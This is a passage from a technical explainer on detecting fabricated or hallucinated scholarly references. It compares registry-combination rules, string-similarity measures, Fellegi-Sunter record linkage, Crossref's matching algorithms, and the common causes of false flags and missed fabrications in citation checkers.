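Data School accepted any sufficiently similar title among the top five Google Scholar results and described no exception for citation-only records. Ignoring those records is safer when judging a single reference. This will produce some false flags for old or print-only works, which a person can then check.

DOI registries can also become contaminated with AI-generated papers by invented authors. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on such papers and points out that anyone with a free account on the repository Zenodo can upload a document and receive a DOI for it. Many of the papers carried publication dates earlier than their upload dates. A reference to one of them points to a real document, so a lookup will correctly report a match. OpenAlex has probably taken in more such papers since it began adding repository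 records on a large scale.

### Combining registries

Most checkers consult several registries, and they need a rule for cases where the results differ. Suppose a checker has 1,000 references, 980 of them real and 20 fabricated. It can use two registries, each of which lists 95% of the real works and also has a contaminated record for 10% of the fabricated ones. If the gaps and the contaminated records in one registry are unrelated to those in the other, the average results are:

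| Rule | Real references flagged | Fabricated references passed | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one registry | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| Accept a hit in either registry | 2.5 | 3.8 | 87% |
| Require a hit in both | 96 | 0.2 | 17% |

With the either-hit rule, the checker flags a real reference only if both registries lack it, which happens for 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of real references. But a fabricated reference passes if it matches a contaminated record in either registry, and 19% do. Requiring a hit in both registries lets almost no fabricated references through, but it flags every real work missing from either one.

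When a person has to look into every flag, the either-hit rule is usually better because it produces far fewer false flags. Data School used it, and so did a *Lancet* audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Requiring agreement makes more sense when a program adds references to a text and nobody will read them first, because the program can replace a real reference that it has wrongly rejected.

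These figures change if the registries copy from one another. If one registry is a complete copy of the other, both rules give the same result as a single registry, with 49 false flags and two fabricated references passed. The checker would still report two confirmations for each fabricated reference it passed. Copying only the contaminated records is worse for the agreement rule, which would then pass two fabricated references and still flag 96 real ones. Partial copying is normal. OpenAlex, for example, takes in Crossref's records, so a match in both may be one publisher's deposit counted twice.

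Registries also share gaps without copying from each other, because the same kinds of work are hard for all of them to find. If 30 of the 49 works missing from one registry were also missing from the other, the either-hit rule would leave 30 false flags instead of two or three. The overlap seems to be large. Data School's staff manually checked references that four databases and a web search had all failed to find, and fewer than one in ten were ghosts.

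Adding more registries of the same kind therefore brings diminishing returns. It helps more to ask whether a registry ought to contain the work. Naddaf and Quill describe how Grounded AI's tool does this by treating a missing work as especially suspicious if databases index the journal it supposedly appeared in. If a publisher deposits every issue of a journal with Crossref, the absence of a 2024 article from that journal is strong evidence of fabrication. But failing to find a 1974 report in Portuguese is hardly evidence, however many registries the checker has searched.

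## Matching a reference to a record

Once a checker has its registries, it has to decide whether any record in them describes the work that a reference names. Programs differ in the details, but most go through these steps:

1. Resolve the identifier, if there is one, and compare the record's title, authors, year and venue with the printed reference. If they agree, the verdict is a match and the program can stop.
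2. If there is no identifier, or it leads to the wrong record, clean the reference by removing leftover markup and punctuation and putting the text in lower case. Some programs also split the text into fields.
3. Search the registry and keep the most promising results as candidates.
4. Score each candidate for its similarity to the reference.
5. Discard any candidate that scores below a threshold.
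6. Validate the best remaining candidate against details that the score may have missed, such as the volume or first page.
7. Return a verdict: match, conflict, "not found" or out of scope.

Starting with identifiers saves a lot of searching. The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers covered 126 million references. According to CIDRAP, the auditors first compared each reference with the record for its claimed identifier, then searched four databases only for those that still looked wrong after several filters.

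Retrieving candidates and scoring them are separate steps because carefully comparing a reference with all of Crossref's 186 million records would take far too long. The search can be crude, but it must return the right record, because later steps only examine the records it finds. Fatcat's *Bibliographic Entity Fuzzy Match and Verification*, a design document for the Internet Archive's catalogue of scholarly works, therefore allows false candidates at this stage to miss fewer real ones.

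The same document describes how Semantic Scholar retrieves candidates. Its program drops words such as "a" and "the", then files each title under its first three remaining words and again under its last three. The program can therefore still find a title with a garbled beginning by its last three words. Titles such as "Abstract" and "Index" are useless for searching because thousands of records have them, so Fatcat's design would block any attempt to match those records by title.

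### Comparing two titles

The usual measure of similarity between two strings is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

A program finds the distance by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the lowest cost of turning the first *i* characters of one string into the first *j* characters of the other. That cost is the smallest of three numbers:

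- the cell above plus 1, for a deletion
- the cell to the left plus 1, for an insertion
- the diagonal neighbour, plus 1 if the two characters differ

The last cell holds the distance between the complete strings.

Suppose an author cites Agrawal and colleagues' paper from memory as "Do Language Models Know When They Hallucinate References?" After cleaning, the two titles are:

- record: do language models know when theyre hallucinating references
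- reference: do language models know when they hallucinate references

Turning "theyre" into "they" takes two deletions, and turning "hallucinating" into "hallucinate" takes one substitution and two deletions, so the distance is 5. The longer title has 60 characters including spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 5/60, or about 0.92.

Another common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of elements two sets share by the number that occur in either. The two titles share six of their ten distinct words, so their word-level Jaccard similarity is 0.60. A threshold of 0.90 would accept the reference under the previous measure but reject it under this one, so a threshold taken from someone else's program is meaningless unless you know which measure it was used with.

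Neither measure works well when an author paraphrases a title. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, a summary of the *Lancet* audit, gives the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The indexed title begins "Depression and anxiety symptoms during the transition to early adulthood" and then spells out "ID" (intellectual disabilities). The full indexed title is 68 characters longer than the cited one, so the edit distance is at least 68 and the similarity at most 0.40. The auditors still judged the reference a probable error, not a fabrication. A program has to weigh the title against other evidence to reach that kind of verdict.

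### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians worked out how to match records long before anyone checked references by computer. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The two sets had no common identifier, only names, initials, birthplaces and some ages, any of which could be wrong. According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), their program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were false.

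Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the approach into a general theory in 1969. Their model needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the two records really refer to the same thing.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees if they do not.

If the field agrees, it contributes a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*). If it disagrees, it contributes log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The program adds up the weights, and because the logarithm is base 2, each extra point in the total doubles the odds that the pair is a match.

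Agreement on a field is stronger evidence of a match when it is unlikely to happen by chance. *Fellegi Sunter*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Justice's Analytical Services, compares sex with date of birth. Two unrelated people have the same sex about half the time, so agreement is worth at most one point. They have the same date of birth about once in 10,000 pairs, so agreement can be worth 13. For the same reason, a match on an unusual author surname is better evidence than a match on a common one.

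The program then compares the total with two thresholds. It links the pair if the total is above the upper threshold, doesn't link it if the total is at or below the lower one, and reports a possible link for a person to review if the total is in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of the two kinds of error, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review.

The 2025 Copilot entry, which has the right title and three wrong authors, shows how the model works. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Here *u* is the probability that a field agrees with a wrong candidate returned by the search. The venue counts as agreeing if the conference series is the same.

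| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees | Copilot entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title, nearly identical | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 | +6.6 |
| First author's surname | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −4.3 | −4.3 |
| Year, within one | 0.95 | 0.20 | +2.2 | −4.0 | +2.2 |
| Venue | 0.80 | 0.10 | +3.0 | −2.2 | +3.0 |
| Total | | | +17.4 | −14.8 | +7.5 |

With an upper threshold of 10 and a lower threshold of 0, the program would automatically link a correct reference to the paper, which would score 17.4. It would reject a different paper by other authors from the same conference, which would score −3.4. The Copilot entry scores 7.5, so it goes to a person, who would see at once that the authors are wrong.

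With an upper threshold of 7, the program would have linked the entry without review. The link would be correct, because the record does belong to the cited title, but the total score would not show that the author lists differ. A checker therefore has to keep the field-by-field comparison after it finds the record, because reporting only the total can hide an invented author list when the title is correct.

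To turn the score into a probability, the program also needs the proportion of compared pairs that match. Suppose every search returns 20 candidates, one of them right. Before any comparison, the odds that a given candidate is right are 1 to 19. A score of 7.5 multiplies those odds by about 184, which gives a 91% probability that the candidate is the right record.

### Where the weights come from

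A program can estimate *m* and *u* from hand-labelled pairs, or infer them from the patterns of agreement in unlabelled data. Simply adding the weights assumes that, among true matches and among false ones, agreement in one field is independent of agreement in another. References break this assumption. Two papers from the same proceedings agree on both year and venue, so the 5.2 points for these fields in the table partly count the same fact twice. Two papers by the same group often have similar titles as well as the same authors.

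As a result, the model's predicted error rates often don't hold in practice. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* reports that the staff who matched the 1990 US census with a follow-up survey set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs.

Many programs skip the probabilities and set everything by hand. Guenci and colleagues match references to OpenCitations Meta, an open collection of bibliographic records, with a points system:

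| Field | Points |
|---|---|
| DOI | 15 |
| Title | 14 if identical, down to 10 at 75% similarity |
| Pages | 8 |
| First author | 7 |
| Volume | 3 |
| Exact year | 1 |

The program tries up to six queries, starting with year and DOI and moving on to combinations such as year, volume and first page. It accepts the first candidate that scores at least 26 of the 48 possible points. If no candidate does, it has a parser extract more fields from the raw reference and tries again. It also accepts the best candidate if it scores at least 23 points.

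Under these rules, a reference with only the exact title, first author and year scores 22 and is rejected even if every word is correct, but one with the exact title, year, volume and pages scores 26 and is accepted even if the author is invented. Unlike the Fellegi-Sunter model, the points system never subtracts points for a disagreement. That is reasonable for building a citation index, where a misprinted author shouldn't break a link, but a program that looks for metadata errors can't rely on the score alone.

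Two thresholds with a review zone between them are also useful without a probability model. CRAN's *How the matching thresholds were calibrated* describes an R package that searches bibliographies for retracted papers. When a reference has no identifier, the package reports it as retracted only if the title similarity is at least 0.985 and the year and first author agree. Otherwise, if the similarity is at least 0.90, it reports a possible match for the user to verify.

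In a test on 599 references, the package asserted a retraction for all 200 retracted papers with exact titles and for none of the 199 sound papers. When the testers dropped about 15% of the words from the retracted papers' titles, the package asserted a retraction for only 6.5% of them and left most of the others as possible matches. Lowering the second threshold to 0.86 would also have brought up 43.7% of the sound papers. The lack of false assertions is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

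### Crossref's four algorithms

The most informative public tests of reference matching come from Crossref, which has to find DOIs for references that publishers deposit without them. In 2018, *Matchmaker, matchmaker, make me a match* compared Crossref's existing method with three versions of a simpler one.

The legacy method parses the reference into fields and compares them with the records. If the parser mislabels part of the title as the journal name, the comparison goes wrong too.

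Search-based matching sends the whole reference to a search engine as a query, so it doesn't need a parser. It returns the top result if the engine's relevance score is above a threshold. No single threshold suits both long and short references, because one with a long title gives the search engine much more to match than one that consists of three surnames, a journal, a year and some numbers, as chemists' references often do.

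The second version divides the relevance score by the length of the reference before applying the threshold. The third adds validation by keeping every result whose length-normalised score passes the threshold as a candidate, then checking whether the candidate's year, volume, issue, pages and first author's surname occur in the reference. It combines these checks with the relevance score and returns the best candidate if the combined score passes a second threshold. This version can choose a record that the search engine ranked third, and it can reject a top result whose volume and pages don't match the reference.

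### How well they matched

For the first test, Crossref took 2,500 random records and added 4,874 similar ones to make the programs more likely to make mistakes. It then generated a reference to each of the 7,374 records in 11 styles. Three styles had no titles, two had artificial typing and spacing errors, and three were crude strings that no journal would print.

On these references, the legacy method had 99.3% precision and 42.0% recall. Search with validation had almost the same precision, 99.2%, but much higher recall, 79.0%. The legacy method did badly on the crude and faulty strings, while the search methods had the most trouble with short references that lacked a title.

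The generated references were too tidy in one respect, because their details came straight from the records that the programs had to find. For Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time*, the same researcher, Dominika Tkaczyk, drew 2,000 unstructured references that publishers had deposited without a DOI. She assigned the correct DOI to each, or none if there was no record, mostly by hand. The results differed considerably:

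| Method | Generated: precision | Generated: recall | Real: precision | Real: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing (legacy) | 99.3% | 42.0% | 99.0% | 86.9% |
| Search, simple threshold | 98.9% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| Search, length-normalised threshold | 98.7% | 79.1% | 77.1% | 91.2% |
| Search with validation | 99.2% | 79.0% | 98.1% | 94.6% |

Recall rose for every method, probably because real references contain fewer of the bizarre formats that Crossref had generated. The two tests also used different averaging methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Precision barely changed for the legacy method and search with validation, but it fell sharply for the two searches without validation.

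Many of the remaining errors had little to do with the algorithm. Some Crossref records lacked authors or page numbers. Some references contained leftover markup or were several references run together. In a few cases the program found a related work, such as the book instead of the chapter.

A third test used 2,000 structured references, which publishers had already divided into fields. Crossref reports 98.3% precision and 95.0% recall for search with validation, compared with 99.3% precision and 92.8% recall for the older method, a tolerant database query. Structure makes comparison easier, but 76% of the structured references without DOIs had no article title, and 15% had fewer than four fields. With so little to search for, the search often ranked the right record near the top but not first. Search with validation could still find it, in one case even though the reference gave page "533"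 instead of "S33".

### What Crossref runs now

Search with validation performed best overall in both tests on real references, and Crossref has published a Java version that anyone can run. Crossref's *Metadata matching* page also links to code for a recommended strategy for unstructured references. When Crossref last updated that page in July 2025, it was still matching references with its legacy system, which it planned to replace in the third phase of a wider rebuild.

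The rebuild has started with research funders' names, and references are to follow later. Crossref's *Matching funders in scholarly metadata* (April 2026) describes a program that normalises the name, retrieves 15 to 20 candidates, filters out generic names, scores the rest and returns nothing if the match is uncertain. Its headline precision is 99% and its recall 81%, but these figures give common names more weight and count near-equivalents as correct. When each name is counted once and only exact answers are accepted, precision is 94% and recall is 60%.

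The legacy matcher has made many errors of one kind. Kriváchy (2025), in *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals*, noticed that five of the ten most cited articles in *Scientific Reports* had the article number 1, and that the same was true of *Nature Communications*. Online-only journals number their articles and have no continuous page numbers. But in most formats, the publisher's API left out the article number and gave every article a starting page of 1. References built from these data pointed to page 1 of a volume, and matching programs matched them to Article 1.

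Crossref then found about 150,000 wrong links to Springer Nature works, according to *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links*. Roughly a quarter came from publishers and three quarters from Crossref's own matcher. On 29 January 2026, Crossref changed its matching rules to prevent the same errors in new references, but left the older links to be corrected later.

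The 150,000 links are a tiny fraction of Crossref's citation links, which passed two billion in 2026, about half of them from automated matching. But the 150,000 are only the errors that someone happened to notice. If the legacy methods' error rates in the two tests on real references held for all one billion automated links, between seven and ten million would be wrong. A checker that finds a DOI in a deposited reference should therefore establish who added it. If Crossref's matcher did, the DOI is only the result of an earlier match and doesn't show that the author gave a working identifier.

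### References with no record to find

All of these tests measure whether a program can find the correct record for a reference that is almost certainly genuine. A fabrication checker must also recognise when no correct record exists, and the tests differ greatly in how much they show about that ability.

| Test | References | References with no true record | Of these, falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
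| Crossref, generated | 81,114 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Crossref, real unstructured | 2,000 | 806 | 15, with validation |
| Crossref, real structured | 2,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Guenci and colleagues, hand-annotated | 3,561 | 6 | 0 |

Guenci and colleagues report 100% precision and 75.7% recall on their hand-annotated set, but the precision figure is almost meaningless because their evaluation counted a match as false only if the program returned the DOI of one of the six works missing from OpenCitations Meta. If the program linked a reference to any other wrong DOI, recall fell but precision did not.

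The test on unstructured references is much more useful. Search with validation wrongly matched 15 of the 806 references that had no record, a false-match rate of 1.9%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for references like these is probably between 1% and 3%.

Validation accounted for most of the difference. The search with a length-normalised threshold must have falsely matched at least 218 (27%) of the 806 references that had no record. Its precision and recall imply 323 wrong links in total, and at most 105 of these can belong to references that had a record, because it linked all the other references with records correctly. False matches of this kind could not occur with generated references, which all had a record to find, and this helps explain why the searches without validation looked so good on them.

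The 1.9% rate still may not hold for fabricated references. Crossref collected its sample years before ChatGPT, so the references without a record were mostly real works that have no Crossref DOI, such as old books and reports. We have no particular reason to expect these to resemble any record in the registry. A language model makes up a title from a field's typical vocabulary and often adds the names of people who work in that field, so a fabricated reference can be much closer to an existing record.

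Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. He didn't recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Google Scholar had apparently matched the faulty reference to his real work.

In the Fellegi-Sunter model, such imitation raises *u*, the probability that a field agrees with the wrong record. If *u* for titles rises from 0.01 to 0.10, a matching title adds 3.2 points instead of 6.6. A program that keeps the old weight will overestimate the probability that it has found the right record.

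The probability that a match is correct also depends on the share of references that have a record. In the Copilot example, a score of 7.5 meant a 91% probability of a correct match, assuming that every search returned one correct record among 20 candidates. If only a tenth of the references had a record, the same score would mean a 48% probability. A threshold that Crossref tuned on ordinary bibliographies could therefore accept many false matches in a list that a model wrote from memory.

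Fabricated references may also be easier to reject in some ways, because models tend to invent the volume and page numbers along with the title, and validation checks these details. If the invented numbers contradict the record, the false-match rate could be lower than 1.9%. Crossref's tests can't show which effect is stronger. Crossref advises evaluating a matcher on examples representative of the data it will have to match, which for a fabrication checker includes fabricated references.

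## How fuzzy matching goes wrong

Matching programs repeat the same few mistakes, and in an audit those mistakes can far outnumber the fabrications. The clearest case is the study of 50 survey papers on language models that İlter posted in January 2026 and later revised drastically.

### An audit and its revision

The first version extracted 5,514 references from the papers' PDFs and labeled the 939 (17.0%) it couldn't resolve as phantoms. Its own breakdown didn't support its claim of widespread fabrication. About 737 of the phantoms (78.5%) were real papers whose details the program had garbled during extraction, and only about 48 (5.1%) looked like pure fabrications. Even if all 48 were fabricated, they would make up only 0.9% of the extracted references.

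As mentioned earlier, none of the 939 turned out to be fabricated. The revised version, which arXiv now lists as *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects four errors:

- The search pattern for DOIs read past the end of the identifiers.
- The extraction step recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers.
- The per-paper statistics are impossible to reproduce.
- The study period was four and a half months, not 16.

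The failed extraction is easy to overlook because it produced no flags. The papers' source files contain 9,281 references, and the first version covered only about three fifths as many. For the revision, İlter searched again for every reference still unresolved or only partly matched, and judged the results by hand. Allowing for chance, the 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references imply a rate between 0.08% and 0.25%, around a hundredth of the original figure. Eleven of the 13 are in two papers, so at most four of the 50 surveys contain any.

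Nine of the 13 are chimeras, which combine a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine carry the real work's correct arXiv number. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. The programs in this one study flagged hundreds of real references and missed most of the chimeras.

### Why real references go unmatched

Fuzzy matching most often goes wrong because the reference was damaged during extraction from a PDF. A PDF records where each character goes on the page, but usually not which characters form a title or a name, so a program has to work that out from the layout. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found that GROBID, a widely used program for this job, often lost the rest of a reference list after a page break, sometimes returning only about ten references from a paper with 50. They solved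 this by using another program to find the reference entries first.

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested their checker, CiteTracer, on nearly the same set of real references in two formats. It wrongly called 34 of 1,023 references (3.3%) hallucinated when they came from BibTeX files, where the fields are already separate, and 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when they came from PDFs, even though the researchers had improved the extraction. A rules-only parser got 85.6% of author fields right, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. Also showing the model a picture of each reference raised title accuracy from 96.5% to 98.5%.

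Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to repair titles. After they removed non-academic sources, 2.33% of references remained unmatched, and better title extraction produced matches for about a third of those. Where the papers' source files are available, it is safer to use them instead of PDFs, as İlter did in the revision.

Text extraction can also corrupt identifiers. A DOI can contain almost any character, so nothing reliably marks its end. If the space after Agrawal and colleagues' DOI disappears, the program may look up "10.18653/v1/2024.findings-eacl.62Accessed", which is not registered. A line break can also cut a DOI short. Without its final 2, this DOI belongs to a different paper in the same volume, so the program reports a conflict instead of "not found". A checker should therefore try trimming the string and joining it to the next line, then search by title, before it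 reports a problem.

If a reference has no identifier, the result of the check depends on the title search. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a test of a checker of that name on 30 previously unseen papers. The model Claude Sonnet reviewed 379 of the checker's findings and judged 60% of them false, 14% correct and the rest uncertain. The false findings came mainly from simple title searches for references in PDFs that lacked DOIs. Samsonau has since replaced that search with a stricter one, and reports that lookups by DOI produce no false flags. That claim is too optimistic, because a badly extracted DOI easily produces a false flag.

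Even when the extraction is perfect, matching can go wrong because a work exists in several versions. *CiteAudit*, a 2026 paper on checking references, is listed with different authors in different bibliographies. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists Zhengqing Yuan first. Li and colleagues leave Yuan out, list Kaiwen Shi first and include Weixiang Sun, who is missing from the other list. Both bibliographies give the same arXiv number. Samsonau cites version 1 and notes that it was withdrawn from arXiv in April 2026, so the author list probably changed between versions. A checker with only one version on record would flag one of these references for an invented co-author. It should compare the reference with every version it can find before reporting a conflict.

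Other causes of false flags are simpler:

| Cause | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The author translated the title | The titles share few words, but the authors, year and pages agree | Search by author, journal, volume and first page |
| The author abbreviated the title | Low title similarity; the other fields agree | Give the other fields more weight, or ask a person |
| The reference has no title | The program searches for the journal name or another fragment | Match on journal, volume and first page, or report that it can't be checked |
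| The author used a nickname or another transliteration | One author seems wrong and everything else agrees | Ask a person |
| The registry's service refuses the request | An empty result, which looks like "not found" | Retry, and record the failure separately |

A service failure can also distort a test. Neralla and colleagues say that when Semantic Scholar limits their requests, their checker may get no candidates and score the reference zero. They tested the checker only on fabricated references, so any such failure would have counted as a successful detection.

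Sakai and colleagues show how many false flags these causes can produce together. They extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers at computational linguistics conferences and concentrated on those that mentioned arXiv or the field's main venues. They flagged a reference if no title in four databases reached a similarity of 0.90. Of the 2,950 papers with at least one flag, they found fabrications in only 295, or one in ten, when they checked by hand.

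The number of flags in a paper helped predict whether it contained a fabricated reference. Of the papers with one flag, 5% did, compared with 61% of those with four. Sakai and colleagues say that parsing errors rarely affect the same bibliography several times. But a parser that can't handle a paper's layout may damage the whole list, so several flags are good evidence of fabrication only if the extracted text looks sound.

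### Why no single threshold works

Data School also accepted titles at a similarity of 0.90. The two pairs of titles below show why raising or lowering that threshold can't solve the problem. Their similarities come from the edit-distance formula given earlier, applied ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

| Titles compared | Same work? | Edit distance | Longer title | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
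| "Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report" and "Qwen3-VL Technical Report" | No | 2 | 25 characters | 0.92 |
| "Phantom References" and its full title | Yes | 71 | 89 characters | 0.20 |

Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL are successive models from Alibaba, with separate reports. After cleaning, the reports' titles differ only where one has "25" and the other has "3". The other pair is the short and full titles of the paper by Russinovich and colleagues. The full title adds the subtitle "Hallucinated Citations That Survive Peer Review at Top-Tier Conferences".

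The threshold has to be above 0.92 to reject the wrong Qwen report, but 0.20 or lower to accept the short title, and a checker with a threshold that low would accept almost anything. At 0.90, the checker gets both pairs wrong.

The same problem occurs with less extreme examples. In *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, which describes a commercial checker, Shmatko and Esau give two pairs of titles that each differ by one word. "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" and "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo" are different works, but their similarity is 0.84. "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" and "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone" are the British and American titles of one book, yet their similarity is lower, at 0.79.

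To handle dropped subtitles, a checker can also compare just the parts of the titles before the colon. "Phantom References" then scores 1.00, but short titles are much more likely to coincide. For example, SUB Göttingen's comparison of OpenAlex versions has the same main title as Henry David Thoreau's book, *Walden*. A match on the main title should therefore count only if the authors match too.

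Even comparing first author, year and venue wouldn't separate the two Qwen reports, which are both 2025 arXiv preprints with Shuai Bai as first author. To tell them apart, the checker must require numbers in titles to match exactly. This rule will produce some new false flags, for example when one source prints "Part 2" and another "Part II", so a mismatch in numbers should be examined more closely before the checker gives a verdict.

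### Why fabricated references find a record

A search engine usually returns the nearest records it has, even if none of them is right. Data School retrieved up to five results from each of four databases, which gave an invented title as many as 20 chances to resemble a real one closely enough to pass. If each of the 20 results had an independent 1% chance of matching, about 18% of invented titles would pass. The true figure is unknown, but retrieving more candidates to help the program find real works always gives fabricated references more chances to match too.

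A correct title can outweigh errors in the rest of the reference. The checker that Neralla and colleagues tested gives the title 60% of the score, the authors 25% and the venue 15%. It labels a reference verified at 80 points or more, partial from 60 to 79, and likely hallucinated below 60. They ran it on 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. It labeled six of them verified, all with title scores of at least 92.9.

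Missing fields made this worse, because the program uses the title score in place of any authors or venue it can't extract. Two of the six references had a real paper's exact title and no venue, and one in three of their cited authors was on that paper. They scored 83.3: 60 for the title, 8.3 for the authors, and 15 for the missing venue. Two others had no extracted authors, so the title counted for 85% or more of their score.

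The Copilot entry, with its correct title and three wrong authors, would score at most 75 and be marked partial. If the parser lost the author list, the same entry would score close to 100. A missing author list should therefore prevent a "verified" verdict, as Neralla and colleagues suggest.

This checker also scores authors by the share of cited surnames that appear on the real paper, so leaving authors out doesn't lower the score. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines the same 100 references and describes one that cites a real paper, "MuSR", but omits two of its authors, adds someone else, and gives the wrong conference and year. Three of the four cited authors are correct, so the author score is 75. One of the six references that passed had that author score and may well be this one.

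Comparing only surnames misses other errors. Samsonau's bibliography credits Ansari's paper to "Jawad Ansari", but the author is Samar Ansari. The reference leads to a real paper with the right surname, so a surname check would accept it.

Neralla and colleagues conclude that author mismatch is the strongest sign of fabrication, which seems to contradict İlter's finding that author mismatch caught two of nine chimeras. The types of fabrication may explain much of the difference. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 NeurIPS references as entirely invented. The nearest record to one of these is a different paper, so its authors don't match. A chimera is harder to catch because the program must find the right record despite an altered title before comparing authors is useful. Besides, GPTZero's checker selected the 100 references, and it treats titles and authors as the critical fields, so the set probably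 contains too few fabrications that can pass an author check.

One remedy is to multiply the field scores instead of adding them, so that a matching title cannot make up for completely wrong authors. Samsonau's newer matching program multiplies scores for title, authors, year and venue and accepts a result of 0.70 or more. But it would reject a real reference that is nearly right in every field, because four scores of 0.90 multiply to 0.66. It would also report the Copilot entry as "not found", although the paper exists and only its authors are wrong.

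Some works share a title. Queen and Zou's 2026 paper is called "The shelf life of LLM findings", and so is Turner's article about it from the same year. Because the title and year both match, only the author names distinguish the two. For generic titles, a program should count a title match as weaker evidence and require the author names to match too.

### Identifiers that lead to another paper

A working identifier can make a fabricated reference look more credible than a real reference that has no identifier. Ansari calls this identifier hijacking. It was the main feature of four of the 100 NeurIPS references and a secondary feature of 29. One example attributes a paper on "few-shot learning" to Alex Wang and four others, but its arXiv number leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. A reader who clicks the link sees a real paper and may not check whether it matches the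 reference.

Invented arXiv numbers are especially likely to lead to real papers. arXiv numbers its papers consecutively within each month, so nearly any number up to that month's total is assigned to a paper. Sakai and colleagues show a published reference whose arXiv number ends in 12345, as if someone had typed a placeholder, but which leads to a real paper by another author. An invented DOI is less likely to match a real one because publishers construct DOI suffixes in many different ways.

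The remedy is to compare the record behind the identifier with the printed reference. Data School checked only whether each DOI existed, so a fabricated reference with another paper's DOI would have passed. Samsonau's checker also compares identifiers with each other. If a reference's DOI leads to one paper and its arXiv number to another, at least one of them is wrong. Language models often mix details from several papers in this way.

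### Comparing field by field

Most of these failures come from combining several comparisons into one score, so a natural improvement is to report a separate result for each field. Existing tools differ in which fields they use. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares five tools, including one that uses title, authors, journal, year and DOI, and another that uses title, author, year and agreement among databases.

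Li and colleagues developed the most detailed classification, with 12 types of result in three classes:

| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Real | An exact match; a difference in formatting, such as an abbreviated venue; a list of authors shortened to "et al." |
| Potential | A nickname or transliteration; a non-academic source; pages, volume or publisher that no source records |
| Hallucinated | A wrong title, author list, venue, year or identifier; pages, volume, publisher or location that a source contradicts |

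The "potential" class separates a lack of evidence from evidence of an error. A wrong page number is "potential" if no source lists the pages and "hallucinated" if one source lists different pages. A reference's class depends on what the checker found, so a better search can move it from one class to the other.

The word "hallucinated" is too strong for some of these errors. Li and colleagues use it for a year that is off by one, which is a common human mistake and can also result from citing a preprint. Other schemes classify the same references quite differently:

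| Scheme | Right title, all authors wrong | Everything right except the year, off by one |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Shmatko and Esau | Fake | Exists, with minor issues |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Likely hallucinated | Not counted |
| Neralla and colleagues | Partial | Verified |

Hallucination rates from these schemes are not comparable, even for the same bibliography. Denny and colleagues use a stricter definition of hallucination in another common case. They don't count a reference as hallucinated if it only omits authors or a venue, as long as the remaining details are correct and lead to the work.

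The number of wrong fields helps to separate fabrications from slips. In Li and colleagues' test on fabricated references from rejected conference papers, the references that CiteTracer caught had an average of 2.24 types of error each. When Sakai and colleagues checked references by hand and found a similar paper, they called the reference fabricated only if at least two key details, such as title and authors, matched no reliable source. This rule protects authors who got one detail wrong, but a reference with a correct title and an invented author list would also pass if its other details were right.

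Field comparisons can also go wrong when a program combines several registries. CheckIfExist, a free web tool (Abbonato, 2026), subtracts points for wrong authors and looks up doubtful references in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It adds ten points if the three registries list at least two of the same authors. That agreement shows that the registry record is sound, but the reference being checked may name entirely different people.

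Under the published formulas, the Copilot entry would get 100 points for its title and lose 50 for its authors. It would then gain 10 because the registries agree on Denny, Kumar and Giacaman. The total of 60 is above the 50 points the tool needs to report that the work exists. That verdict is correct, but the user has to read the accompanying warning about the authors to learn what is wrong.

The same procedure can flag real authors. It confirms only authors who appear in all three registries and lists the others as potentially fabricated. If OpenAlex lacks the paper, the procedure as published would flag every real author. The comparison should leave out any registry that has no record of the paper.

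### Language models as judges

Rules can't cover every harmless variation, so several checkers pass doubtful cases to a language model. The GPTZero checker uses one for pairs like the Tattoo and Stone titles, where the meaning of a word matters more than its spelling.

CiteTracer gives language models a larger role:

1. It looks for evidence in its own store of known papers, then follows links in the reference, queries eight scholarly sources and finally searches the web.
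2. After each of these stages, a program normalises the fields and compares them. If every field agrees with one record, the reference is real and no model needs to judge it.
3. Otherwise, a language model decides whether each difference is a harmless variation, a gap in the evidence or a contradiction.
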